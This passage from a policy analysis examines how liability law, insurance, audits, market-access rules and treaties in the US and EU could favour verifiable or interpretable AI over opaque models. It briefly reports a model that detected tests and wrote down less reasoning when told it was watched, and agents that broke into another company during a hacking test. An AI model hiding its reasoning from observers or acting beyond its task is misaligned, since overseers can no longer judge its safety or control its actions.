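| January 2026 | None listed | Much the same, under a new state commission |
| July 2026 | An audit is relevant evidence | A system's compliance with minimum standards, or its results under an advanced safety standard |
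| September 2026 | An audit is relevant evidence | Internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law |

The advanced standard of July 2026 was the best opportunity for verifiable designs. It would have identified systems that substantially exceeded legal requirements and achieved "demonstrable outcomes" for safety, and experts could have proposed that it include interpretability or proof. The remaining audits are mostly process audits, which a developer can pass with an opaque frontier model.

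The clause on lawsuits makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" in accordance with an identified standard relevant, but doesn't mention the audit's result. A judge would probably want to know what the auditor found, and a bad report could hurt the developer who commissioned it. A law firm's summary on Mondaq calls the clause's exact meaning unclear, but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

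A hypothetical example illustrates how much the reward shrank. Suppose a developer expects claims worth $100 million a year and would normally lose 30% of them by value. Immunity would save it almost $30 million. A presumption that reduced its losses to 25% would save $5 million. Under the law as signed, an audit that reduced them to 29% would save $1 million. If certification cost $2 million a year, the developer would seek it under either of the first two versions but not under the third.

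Fear of lawsuits may strengthen the law's effect. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote to McNerney in August that the clause could push companies into buying audits defensively. A company without one might have to explain to a jury why it had skipped a safety check that the state recognised. The Alliance asked him to add that the absence of an audit could not by itself establish negligence. The signed law does not include this provision, but it does rule out liability based solely on failure to comply with a standard.

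### The governor's order and other states

Nine days after signing the law, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up its implementation. SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), the order brings this deadline forward to 1 May 2027 and sets a deadline of 1 December 2027 for the main work on a registry of AI auditors created by a companion law, AB 1405. The order also asks officials and outside experts to recommend stronger measures by 16 November 2026.

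*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* recommends that licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) turn state standards into tests and continually assess the major developers' models, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The IVOs would need sufficient access to the models and would give regulators their unredacted findings. The recommendations listed in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* include mandatory audits, a state power to shut down dangerous systems, and possibly having officials assign auditors, because auditors who depend on developers for work are under pressure to please them. CalMatters lists no new protection from lawsuits, and California seems to be moving from rewarding audits to requiring them.

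None of this is binding until the legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026). Deeper access to models would at least let independent verification organizations (IVOs) examine more than paperwork, but a standard that every major developer can meet will have to allow opacity.

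Other states have taken up the idea in different forms, including a pilot programme in Connecticut's SB 5 and an IVO proposal in Ohio's HB 628, according to TechNet's letter to the Assembly committee. TechNet warns that each state may end up with its own version of best practice, and that some versions may be technically incompatible. This would be especially hard on small developers of verifiable systems, which would have to pay for several certificates out of much lower sales than a frontier developer has. However, a state could try rewarding interpretability in a pilot without waiting for California.

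To favour verifiable architectures, a legislature could limit legal protection to the property that has been proved. Suppose an insulin pump contains a gatekeeper with a machine-checked proof that the total dose in any four hours stays below a limit set by the patient's doctor. The law could presume that the developer took reasonable care against doses above that limit, and leave other claims unaffected. The developer would still have to show that the patient's pump was running the proved software. An opaque pump with excellent records would not get this presumption.

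### The European presumption of defect

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers software, including AI systems, but not free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law.

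Under European product liability law, an injured person has to prove damage, a defect in the product, and a causal link between the two, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. For AI systems, the defect and the causal link are hard to prove, and the directive takes two steps to make this easier.

The first is disclosure. If an injured person presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the company to make the evidence easy to understand, if the effort is proportionate. If the company fails to disclose the evidence as ordered, the court presumes the product was defective.

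The second step applies when disclosure doesn't settle the matter. The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the injured person would find it excessively difficult to prove them, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that the defect or the causal link is at least likely. The recitals to the directive, which guide its interpretation, list machine learning among the complex technologies that courts should consider. They also give the example of a causal link that the injured person could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The company can still rebut the presumption.

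This is probably the closest that existing law comes to penalizing developers for opacity. A company with an opaque product runs a greater risk of having to prove that it isn't liable. The law doesn't ban opaque products or define explainability.

### One claim against two pumps

Suppose an insulin pump gives a patient eight units before dinner and the patient then collapses. Eight units is a normal dose for a large meal, so it isn't obviously a malfunction. But the patient had taken insulin an hour earlier and suspects the pump failed to account for it.

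The controller in the explainable pump uses a formula much like the one that many people with diabetes apply by hand:

$$\text{dose} = \frac{C}{R} + \frac{G - T}{S} - A.$$

Here $C$ is the carbohydrate in the meal in grams, $R$ is the number of grams that one unit of insulin covers, $G$ and $T$ are the current and target blood sugar, $S$ is how far one unit lowers blood sugar, and $A$ is the insulin still active from earlier doses. The patient entered 60 grams, with $R = 10$. Blood sugar was 180 against a target of 120, with $S = 30$. About three units were still active, so the pump should have given $6 + 2 - 3 = 5$ units. The company's disclosed record contains $A = 0$, so the patient's expert can find in an afternoon that the pump left out the three active units, and the patient can prove the defect without a presumption.

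The opaque pump receives the same information, but a neural network turns it into a dose. The company discloses the network's weights, the training records and a log of every input, but none of the weights is labeled "active insulin". When the expert reruns the network without the earlier dose, the answer barely changes, which is suspicious. The company replies that the network also uses data on sleep, exercise and two weeks of past readings, that eight units may have been reasonable for this patient, and that in trials the network caused fewer collapses than the formula.

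This might have defeated the claim under the old rules. Under the new ones, the patient can argue that the rerun makes a defect likely and that proving more would require explaining the network's inner workings. If the court agrees, it presumes the defect, and the company has to show that eight units was a safe dose. To do that, it has to explain the network, which it could not do when the patient asked.

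The explainable design also helps its maker when the pump is not at fault. If the patient had entered 60 grams but eaten only 20, the maker could use the formula to trace the excess dose to the entry, though the patient might still argue that the pump should have given a warning. The maker of the opaque pump could rerun the network with the correct figure, but would find it harder to show that nothing else contributed.

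Whether explainability saves a manufacturer money overall depends on how readily courts grant the presumption. In a hypothetical year with 100 such claims, each worth €500,000, software faults caused 40 of the injuries and patients' mistakes caused 60. The maker of the explainable pump would pay for exactly the 40 faults, or €20 million. If patients could prove only 10 of the 40 faults in the opaque pump under the old rules, its maker would pay €5 million.

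If courts grant the presumption readily, patients with the opaque pump might win 30 of the 40 justified claims and 15 of the 60 others, at a cost of €22.5 million. If courts are strict, patients might win 15 of the justified claims and 5 of the others, at a cost of €10 million. The final row shows the case where a readable formula lets engineers find the fault after 10 injuries and prevent the other 30.

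| Annual payments | Old rules | Presumption granted readily | Presumption granted rarely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque pump | €5 million | €22.5 million | €10 million |
| Explainable pump, fault not corrected | €20 million | €20 million | €20 million |
| Explainable pump, fault corrected early | €5 million | €5 million | €5 million |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. A company that can explain its product loses more of the liability claims it deserves to lose, so explainability alone may leave it worse off financially. The company benefits if it uses explainability to prevent injuries, or if courts are suspicious enough of opaque products.

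Developers can also reduce the risk without changing the architecture. If the fault is obvious from the outputs, as it would be with a dose of 80 units, the patient doesn't need to know how the network works to prove it, and the two pumps are in the same legal position. In closer cases, complete logs and a way to rerun the system may persuade a court that proof is not excessively difficult. For many companies, this will be much cheaper than building an interpretable controller.

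One of the directive's defences may favour opaque designs. A company can escape liability if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge at the time would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect. A developer might argue that nobody could have found a flaw inside a large network. This argument is easier to make for a neural network than for a formula, though it should fail if better testing would have exposed the flaw. Member states may exclude the defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the 1985 rules, so the outcome of a claim may depend on the country.

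The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so someone wrongly refused a loan because of a bank's model has no claim under it. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring such claims under national law. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's harmful output. For high-risk systems, a defendant could have avoided this presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link.

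That provision would have rewarded explainable systems more directly than anything in the surviving directive. A bank using the two-rule loan model from the FICO competition could have met the condition with a single page. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

### Weil's strict liability

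Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would go further and hold developers liable without proof of a defect or fault. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts or legislatures should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. A developer would then pay for harm resulting from that danger, however careful it had been.

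He objects that negligence is too narrow a test, because a court looks for a specific precaution that the developer should have taken and did not. If no developer yet knows how to make a powerful system safe, there may be no such precaution, and the victims go uncompensated. The developer also knows far more about the system than a court does, so it makes sense to let the developer decide which precautions are worthwhile and to make it pay for the harm that remains.

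Strict liability could favour verifiable designs without anyone having to define them. Suppose an opaque system has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident, and a verifiable alternative has a 0.5% chance. The expected harm is $20 million a year from the opaque system and $5 million from the verifiable one. If the verifiable system costs $12 million a year more to run, a developer under strict liability can expect to save $3 million a year by switching. Under negligence, the developer would probably keep the opaque system, since it could argue in its defence that its competitors all use opaque systems too. If the verifiable system costs $100 million a year more, the developer will keep the opaque one under either rule and pay for any accidents it is liable for.

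The most serious difficulty is that some accidents would cost more than anybody could pay. If a company worth $10 billion runs a one in 10,000 risk each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $100 million a year. But the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $1 million. It has almost no financial reason to reduce the remaining $99 million.

Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When a system causes a smaller accident that reveals the same kind of danger, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took. In the example, if ten such accidents happened each year, each would lead to $9.9 million in punitive damages. These damages would be higher for accidents whose prevention would also do most to prevent a catastrophe. A developer could reduce them by showing that its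 system was less likely to fail on a large scale, and a checkable guarantee would be better evidence of this than a record of past tests.

Someone would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. If the true risk is one in 100,000, the charge in the example should be $990,000 per accident rather than $9.9 million, and a jury could hardly tell the two levels of risk apart. American law also usually reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. For a victim with losses of $500,000, an extra $9.9 million is about 20 times the compensation.

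A more general objection is that developers would pay for all the harm from their models but receive only part of the benefit, so they might withhold useful products. One could reply that governments can already support useful research through grants and prizes, which are better than excusing dangerous products. The objection is stronger when a customer misuses a general-purpose model, for example to commit fraud, because it is not obvious that the developer should pay as much as if the model had acted on its own. Ball's safe harbour would protect a certified developer in these cases.

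Autonomous agents make the basis of liability a more urgent question. CalMatters reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks carried out by its agents. If the courts hold developers liable for what their agents do, developers will have more reason to pay for systems that can prove limits on their actions. If liability depends instead on whether OpenAI had reasonable procedures, the main effect will probably be better procedures.

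### What insurers have done

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. An insurer would then have to judge the risk and charge for it before any accident. In principle, an insurer should prefer a verifiable system, because it can estimate the likely losses more closely and needs a smaller margin for unexpected ones. If two drug pumps each had expected losses of $1 million, the premium might be $1.3 million for one with a proven maximum dose and $2 million for one that nobody understands.

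Many insurers have so far tried to avoid covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded AI risks. An executive at Mosaic, a specialist insurer that declined to cover large language models, told the newspaper that the models were too much of a black box.

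Besides opacity, insurers face the risk of many losses at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the same newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses from one AI provider's mistake. An interpretable model that thousands of companies relied on would pose the same risk unless somebody could prove that the mistake was impossible. Exclusions also tend to be broad. A policy that excludes all generative AI excludes interpretable language models as well as opaque ones.

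Other insurers sell cover that depends on a test or a certificate. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began to back policies from Armilla, a company that assesses AI models. These policies can pay out if a model performs worse than in its original assessment, for instance if a chatbot's accuracy falls well below its initial level. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with a standard called AIUC-1, which covers areas such as security, reliability and accountability. Both reward measured performance and good controls, and companies can get them for products built on opaque frontier models.

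Insurers rarely publish how they set their prices, so it is hard to tell whether explainability lowers a premium. Mosaic's refusal suggests that opacity can at least affect whether cover is available. But insurers rely heavily on past claims, which may put new designs at a disadvantage. An opaque model with millions of users will soon have a long record of accidents from which to calculate a price, while a verifiable design with 50 customers will have almost none. Its developer will have to persuade an underwriter to accept a proof instead. A government could help by sharing the losses on the first such policies until the insurer had enough experience to price them alone.

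## Making verification a condition of market access

A developer can still sell an AI system that an insurer refuses to cover, but a regulator can forbid the sale until the developer has shown that the system is safe. This is the strongest policy available within one country, because it applies to every seller and changes what a verifiable model has to compete with. If opaque models can't pass, a verifiable model can be less capable than frontier models and still compete, as long as it is more useful than whatever remains on sale.

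### Proving that a risk is below a stated number

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of Dalrymple's co-authors on guaranteed safe AI, wants developers to prove that a system is safe before anyone uses it. In September 2026 he criticised Amodei's plan for AI companies to slow down together. According to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a summary of his *Guardian* column, he compared the plan to Boeing releasing a new aircraft every year and hoping there would be time to finish the tests. He wrote that an aircraft enters service only after the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. He put the acceptable risk of losing control of a superintelligent system at about 1 in 100 million a year.

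Other industries already work to such numbers. *Affirmative safety* (2024) notes that American reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. In Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), Russell cites a stricter European limit of 1 in 10 million a year. He says that AI companies, some of which publicly put the risk of extinction at 10–20%, fall short by "a factor of 10 to 50 million". That factor fits his own limit better than the nuclear one, and it compares a yearly risk with a total one, but no reasonable correction would bring the companies near either limit.

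A rule also has to specify whether the limit applies to each system or to all of them together. If 400 reactors each barely met the American limit, one would suffer core damage about every 25 years. If 20 AI systems split a limit of 1 in 100 million equally, each would have to stay below 1 in 2 billion.

No amount of testing could establish numbers this small. Suppose a system takes a billion actions a day, and any of them could cause the harm. To keep the yearly risk below 1 in 100 million, the risk per action has to be below

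$$\frac{10^{-8}}{365 \times 10^{9}} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-20}.$$

By the rule of thumb used for the grid, showing this with 95% confidence would require about $10^{20}$ independent trials without a failure, which would take more than 3,000 years at a billion trials a second.

The trials would also have to resemble real use. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it somebody was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

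For this reason, the kind of approval matters as much as whether approval is required. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, has called for a system like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026). But the FDA judges drugs largely by clinical trials, and it has approved some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. A similar agency for AI might approve an opaque model that did well in trials. To favour verifiable designs, the agency would have to require evidence that trials can't provide.

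AI companies object that they don't know how to meet any numerical limit, according to the Stellar Moments website's summary of one of Russell's talks. Russell answers that nobody would accept this argument from the makers of aircraft or medicines. He is right that ignorance of a risk is a poor reason for an exemption. But according to the same summary, nobody can calculate the risk from a language model until someone understands how it works, so the limit would currently keep every such model off the market.

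Legislators who don't want that outcome could begin with narrower harms. Russell told Handelsblatt in *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft. Speaking to Sinha in *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct*, he suggested naming obviously unacceptable behaviour, such as breaking into other computers, copying itself uncontrollably or advising terrorists on biological weapons. The limits could also vary by harm. In the talk, Russell thought that an AI system impersonating a person might be tolerable once a month.

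### What the regulator would receive

Suppose a company wants to sell an AI agent that maintains software in hospitals, and the law requires proof that the agent has less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of breaking into someone else's computer. The agent is opaque, but a gatekeeper blocks each of its commands unless the gatekeeper can prove that the command affects only computers on an approved list. The company would file five things.

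| What the company files | What the regulator checks |
|---|---|
| An exact definition of the harm, with the limit and the period it covers | Whether the definition includes reaching an outside computer through an approved one |
| A mathematical model of hospital networks and of what each command does | Whether real hospitals match it, including those with old equipment |
| The proof | Whether an independent proof checker accepts it on the regulator's own machines |
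| Evidence for assumptions that the proof takes for granted | How often hardware fails, or staff put the wrong computer on the list |
| A digital fingerprint of the proved software and a procedure for updates | Whether installed copies have the same fingerprint, and which changes need a new proof |

Running the proof checker may take minutes. Most of the work lies in deciding whether the network model and the assumptions are right. Write $p$ for the yearly risk that the proof allows, $q$ for the chance that the network model or an assumption is wrong in a way that matters, and $r$ for the chance that a hospital is running different software. Then

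$$\Pr(\text{harm within a year}) \leq p + q + r.$$

If the regulator can only be confident that $q$ is below 1 in 10,000, it can't certify a risk of one in a million, even if $p$ is zero. A numerical limit should therefore be no stricter than the best evidence about the system's surroundings can support. Such a limit may be useful for a hospital network, but it would probably be too weak to reassure anyone about a chatbot that talks to millions of people.

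A regulator with these skills does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation and found far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on measurement methods, thresholds or who would do the assessing. Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety in the United States. A new agency could borrow from aviation, but it would still have to train or hire people who can judge a world model.

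A condition of sale also comes too late to prevent accidents that happen before a model is sold. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking ability broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *Taking control* (2023) proposes that companies demonstrate safety before they develop a critical system. This is much harder, because the proof has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet. It might be more practical to require proof about the computers used to train and test models, for instance that no program on them can reach the internet.

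### Weaker forms of the rule

A legislature could instead make it easier for verifiable systems to reach the market. One way is a *presumption of compliance*, which treats a system as lawful if it meets a published standard, while other developers have to prove compliance another way. The government could also offer faster approval or fewer duties, such as an exemption from annual reports.

Faster approval could offset a large compute penalty for interpretable models. Suppose a new general-purpose model must wait a year for approval, or only a month if it passes a stated test of interpretability. If the effective compute behind opaque models grows 15-fold a year, it grows about 12-fold in the 11 months saved. The shorter wait would then make up for a compute penalty of about 12-fold, which is roughly the penalty of the ParityTransformer but far below that of the weight-sparse models. An interpretable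 model would still cost more to run, and the advantage would disappear if the agency began to approve opaque models quickly too.

An exemption from paperwork is worth much less than market access. If it saves a developer $2 million a year, the developer still won't spend $10 billion training an interpretable model when an opaque one costs $100 million. But the exemption might be enough reason for a bank to choose an interpretable model if that model is already about as accurate as the alternative.

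### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes market access conditional for "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems for hiring, marking exams and scoring individuals' credit. Once these provisions take effect, providers will have to get such a system assessed for conformity with the act before selling it. For most of these uses, they may do the assessment themselves.

The act's main transparency duty, in Article 13, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the business using it to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, its known limits and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output.

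A loan model that adds up ten visible scores would clearly meet this duty. A neural network might too, if it came with careful instructions and a tool that estimates which facts mattered most. Interpreting an output can mean knowing that a score of 0.8 calls for a second look, without knowing how the network arrived at it. The act separately gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, including refusals of credit. This explanation covers the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision, and a lender could write it without tracing the calculation.

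The act's presumption of compliance could be more selective. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and a system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A standard for credit scoring could require the score to be a sum of parts that a loan officer can see, or require proof that the score is monotonic. Providers of interpretable models would then have an easy route to the market. Because following a standard is voluntary, providers of opaque models would keep their access and could still argue that they meet Article 13 in some other way, though with less certainty and higher legal costs.

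General-purpose models come under separate rules, and their developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. For the most capable models, the code normally requires independent outside evaluators. A developer can skip them for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which must have been on the market before the code appeared or have passed a full risk assessment. The new model qualifies only if it does not score materially higher on relevant capability tests. Its developer must also be unaware of any new way it could cause the harm, and of any difference in architecture, behaviour or safeguards that would increase the risk.

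To make this comparison, a developer needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, including its architecture and safeguards. The code assumes that developers know their own models this well. A large company that releases a cheaper version of last year's opaque model can compare the two and may not need outside evaluators. A new company with an equally capable but interpretable model has no earlier model of its own, and its competitors are unlikely to share the details of theirs. It would have to pay for an outside evaluation, even though an outsider could check its model more easily than the large company's.

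Developers can't safely base the comparison on test scores alone. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the code's commitments should be read in light of their purpose, so a developer that knows its new model has learned to recognise tests shouldn't rely on equal scores. But the exemption favours models that resemble familiar ones. The code could correct this by also exempting a model from outside evaluation for any risk that its developer has ruled out with a checkable proof, which needs no reference model.

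### What happened in credit scoring

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have required American lenders that refuse an applicant to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The official commentary accepts several methods of choosing the reasons. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed.

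The main reasons are simple to identify if the score is a sum. Suppose an applicant gets 60 points for payment history, where those who just passed average 100; 20 for the age of the accounts, where they average 45; and 85 for the amounts owed, where they average 95. The gaps are 40, 25 and 10 points, so payment history is the main reason, followed by the age of the accounts.

In a neural network, one fact may matter only in combination with another, so there are no separate points to compare. Suppose the network gives a typical applicant a 5% risk of default. A high card balance alone raises this to 10% and a short credit history alone to 6%, but together they raise it to 25%. If the lender adds the balance first, the balance accounts for 5 percentage points and the short history for 15. If it adds the history first, the history accounts for 1 point and the balance for 19. A common technique,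 the Shapley value, averages the two results, giving the balance 12 points and the history 8. The lender would then name the balance as the main reason, though other methods would name the history.

The commentary also says that a lender must disclose the actual reasons but need not explain why a factor matters. An applicant may learn that the age of a car counted against them without learning what it has to do with repaying a loan. The rule therefore creates demand for software that extracts reasons from opaque models, as well as for interpretable models.

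The rule may have little to do with lenders' preference for simple scores, since Fair Isaac was selling such scores in the 1950s, before the rule existed. A convincing study would have to compare lenders subject to the rule with similar lenders who are not.

The evidence on accuracy is also mixed. Chen and colleagues' interpretable model matched the best opaque ones on FICO's data. But Blattner, Nelson and Spiess's study of consumer lending, *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), found that complex models did better than simple, fully transparent ones if the regulator inspected them with tools aimed at a specific problem, such as racial disparities. Lenders and the regulator would both prefer that arrangement. The simple models in the study may have been weaker than the best interpretable ones available. Even so, the result is a serious argument against making every lender use a transparent model,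 though a much weaker one against accepting transparency as one way to comply.

Bank supervisors also issue guidance on managing the risk of faulty models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April, replaced the version that had applied since 2011. It treats complexity as a source of risk and recommends more rigorous testing for more complex models, so a bank might save some work by choosing a simple one. When a bank can't easily evaluate the theory behind a model, the guidance suggests using measures of interpretability or comparing the model with others instead.

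But the guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. According to KPMG, the agencies plan to ask for information about these technologies. For now, the guidance mostly covers traditional models that have good interpretable alternatives, and it includes nothing specific about language models, which lack such alternatives.

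### What American governments ask of frontier developers

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. From 2028 these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in one incident. An independent auditor must check every year whether they comply.

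The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the task, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. However, the developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes its own precautions. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audits confirm compliance with companies' "own standards". The auditor also assesses internal controls, such as whether senior staff have enough authority. A developer with a well-run safety department would pass even if its model were opaque, while one with poor records might fail even if its model were interpretable.

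The act does contain a condition of market access. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois only if it files a disclosure statement and pays a fee. The statement covers details such as the company's names, its offices and, if it is privately held, anyone who owns 5% or more. A legislature could later require this filing to include a proof or a test of interpretability, without creating a new permit system. Latham & Watkins (2026) report that violations of the act carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Even the higher penalty is less than 1% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company covered.

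The federal government has explicitly avoided requiring a licence. Executive Order 14409 (reproduced in Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) asks agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Because the tests measure what a model can do, an interpretable model and an opaque one with equal hacking ability would receive the same treatment.

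In practice, the government has been less restrained. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills. ARI (2026) went further in August, claiming that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, American developers already face a condition of market access, but that condition can't reward verifiable designs because nobody outside the government knows how to meet it.

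On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord promising internal controls and outside auditors. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* dismisses the accord as voluntary and non-binding and demands licensing with independent tests before release. Even a binding version would mostly reward good process. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and the overall pace of development. A developer could comply with rules in any of these areas and still build an opaque model.

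### Arguments for and against

The best argument for an access rule is that being careful does not put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals have to be equally careful. OpenAI's safety framework reflects the pressure to keep up. As Rodriguez notes, it allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. An access rule removes this pressure within the market it covers, while buying preferences and insurance discounts leave it in place. The rule also applies to developers who do not want a government contract or an insurance policy.

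Critics answer that delay does harm. If an AI system would help doctors find tumours, patients go without that help for every month it spends in review. Supporters can reply that existing models would stay available and that businesses have barely begun to use them. This reply is fair for general-purpose models, but weaker for a medical system that does something no earlier one could. A regulator could limit this harm by requiring proof only for harms that are both severe and possible to specify, and by letting developers update a system without a new review as long as the original proof still applies.

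Another worry is that the largest companies will write rules that only they can afford to follow. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* quotes Aidan Gomez, the founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, who asks whether a few dominant companies should set safety standards for the whole world. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, sees the dominant companies' calls for intervention as requests for protection from competition. Exempting small companies only partly solves this problem. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute that thresholds like the one in Illinois spare them the extra work.

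How much a rule entrenches the leading companies depends on what it requires. If documents and audits cost $20 million, a company with $100 million in revenue spends a fifth of that on compliance, while a company with $20 billion spends a thousandth. A rule requiring proof or interpretability would be hardest on the leaders, because their existing products are opaque. A small company with a verifiable design could gain from such a rule, provided the government kept the cost of checking low, for example by paying for shared tools and assessors. The leading companies are therefore likely to support audits more readily than limits on opacity.

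Developers might also move away if a rule applies where they develop models. Moving wouldn't exempt them from a rule that applies where they sell, since a company that moves its engineers to Texas still needs permission to serve customers in Chicago. The company could stop serving those customers, but whether it would depends on the size of the market. If complying cost $1 billion a year, a developer that earns $10 billion a year in the United States would leave a state with 4% of its sales, because it would give up only $400 million. According to Dougherty (2026), lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York together make up about 40% of the American AI market. If all three adopted the same rule, leaving would cost the developer $4 billion a year, so it would probably comply.

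That calculation assumes compliance is possible at some price. If no version of the company's model could pass, all three states would go without it, and their residents would have a strong reason to reach it through a connection in another state or to download an opaque model with published weights. The rule also wouldn't affect opaque models that companies or armies in other countries build for their own use. Only an agreement between governments could restrict those.

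## Writing treaties that need inspectable systems

A government can try to stop a foreign army from using opaque models by agreeing not to use them either, but only if each side can tell whether the other is complying. If only verifiable models passed inspection, a treaty would give both sides a reason to build them. However, most of what inspectors could check in the near future has little to do with how a model works.

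### What inspectors would have to check

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues examine how states could verify AI agreements. They deliberately make the task hard by assuming that developers can spread training over many small data centres, that algorithms will improve quickly, and that treaties may cover secret military work. They still conclude that states, which cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, could do so after about five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even then.

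States could monitor the naval treaties of the early 20th century without inspections, because nobody could hide a battleship under construction. A satellite can show the size of a data centre but not whether its chips are training a hacking model or running a shopping assistant, so verifying an AI treaty requires the inspected state's help.

| Claim | How inspectors could check it | Must they understand the model? |
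|---|---|---|
| We have this many AI chips, in these places | Satellite images, sales records, visits | No |
| We trained this model with this much computing, on this data | Tamper-evident records from chips or network equipment | No |
| The model in use is the one we declared | Comparison of digital fingerprints | No |
| Our staff do no secret work on banned systems | Interviews, access records, protection for whistle-blowers | No |
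| The model passes the agreed tests | Tests on a computer that both sides trust | No, but a pass covers only those tests |
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | Tests and limits on training, as indirect evidence | Yes, for strong assurance |
| The system will never take a forbidden action | A formal proof about the whole system | Yes, at least the part that enforces the rule |

The records in the second row can come from the AI chips themselves or from separate devices, for example on the network cables between the chips. Some leading chips already have useful security features. Adding new features would take years, and nobody can fully examine a finished cutting-edge chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues think engineers could build the separate devices much faster, perhaps within months. These devices don't need the most advanced chips, so the two sides could manufacture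 them together.

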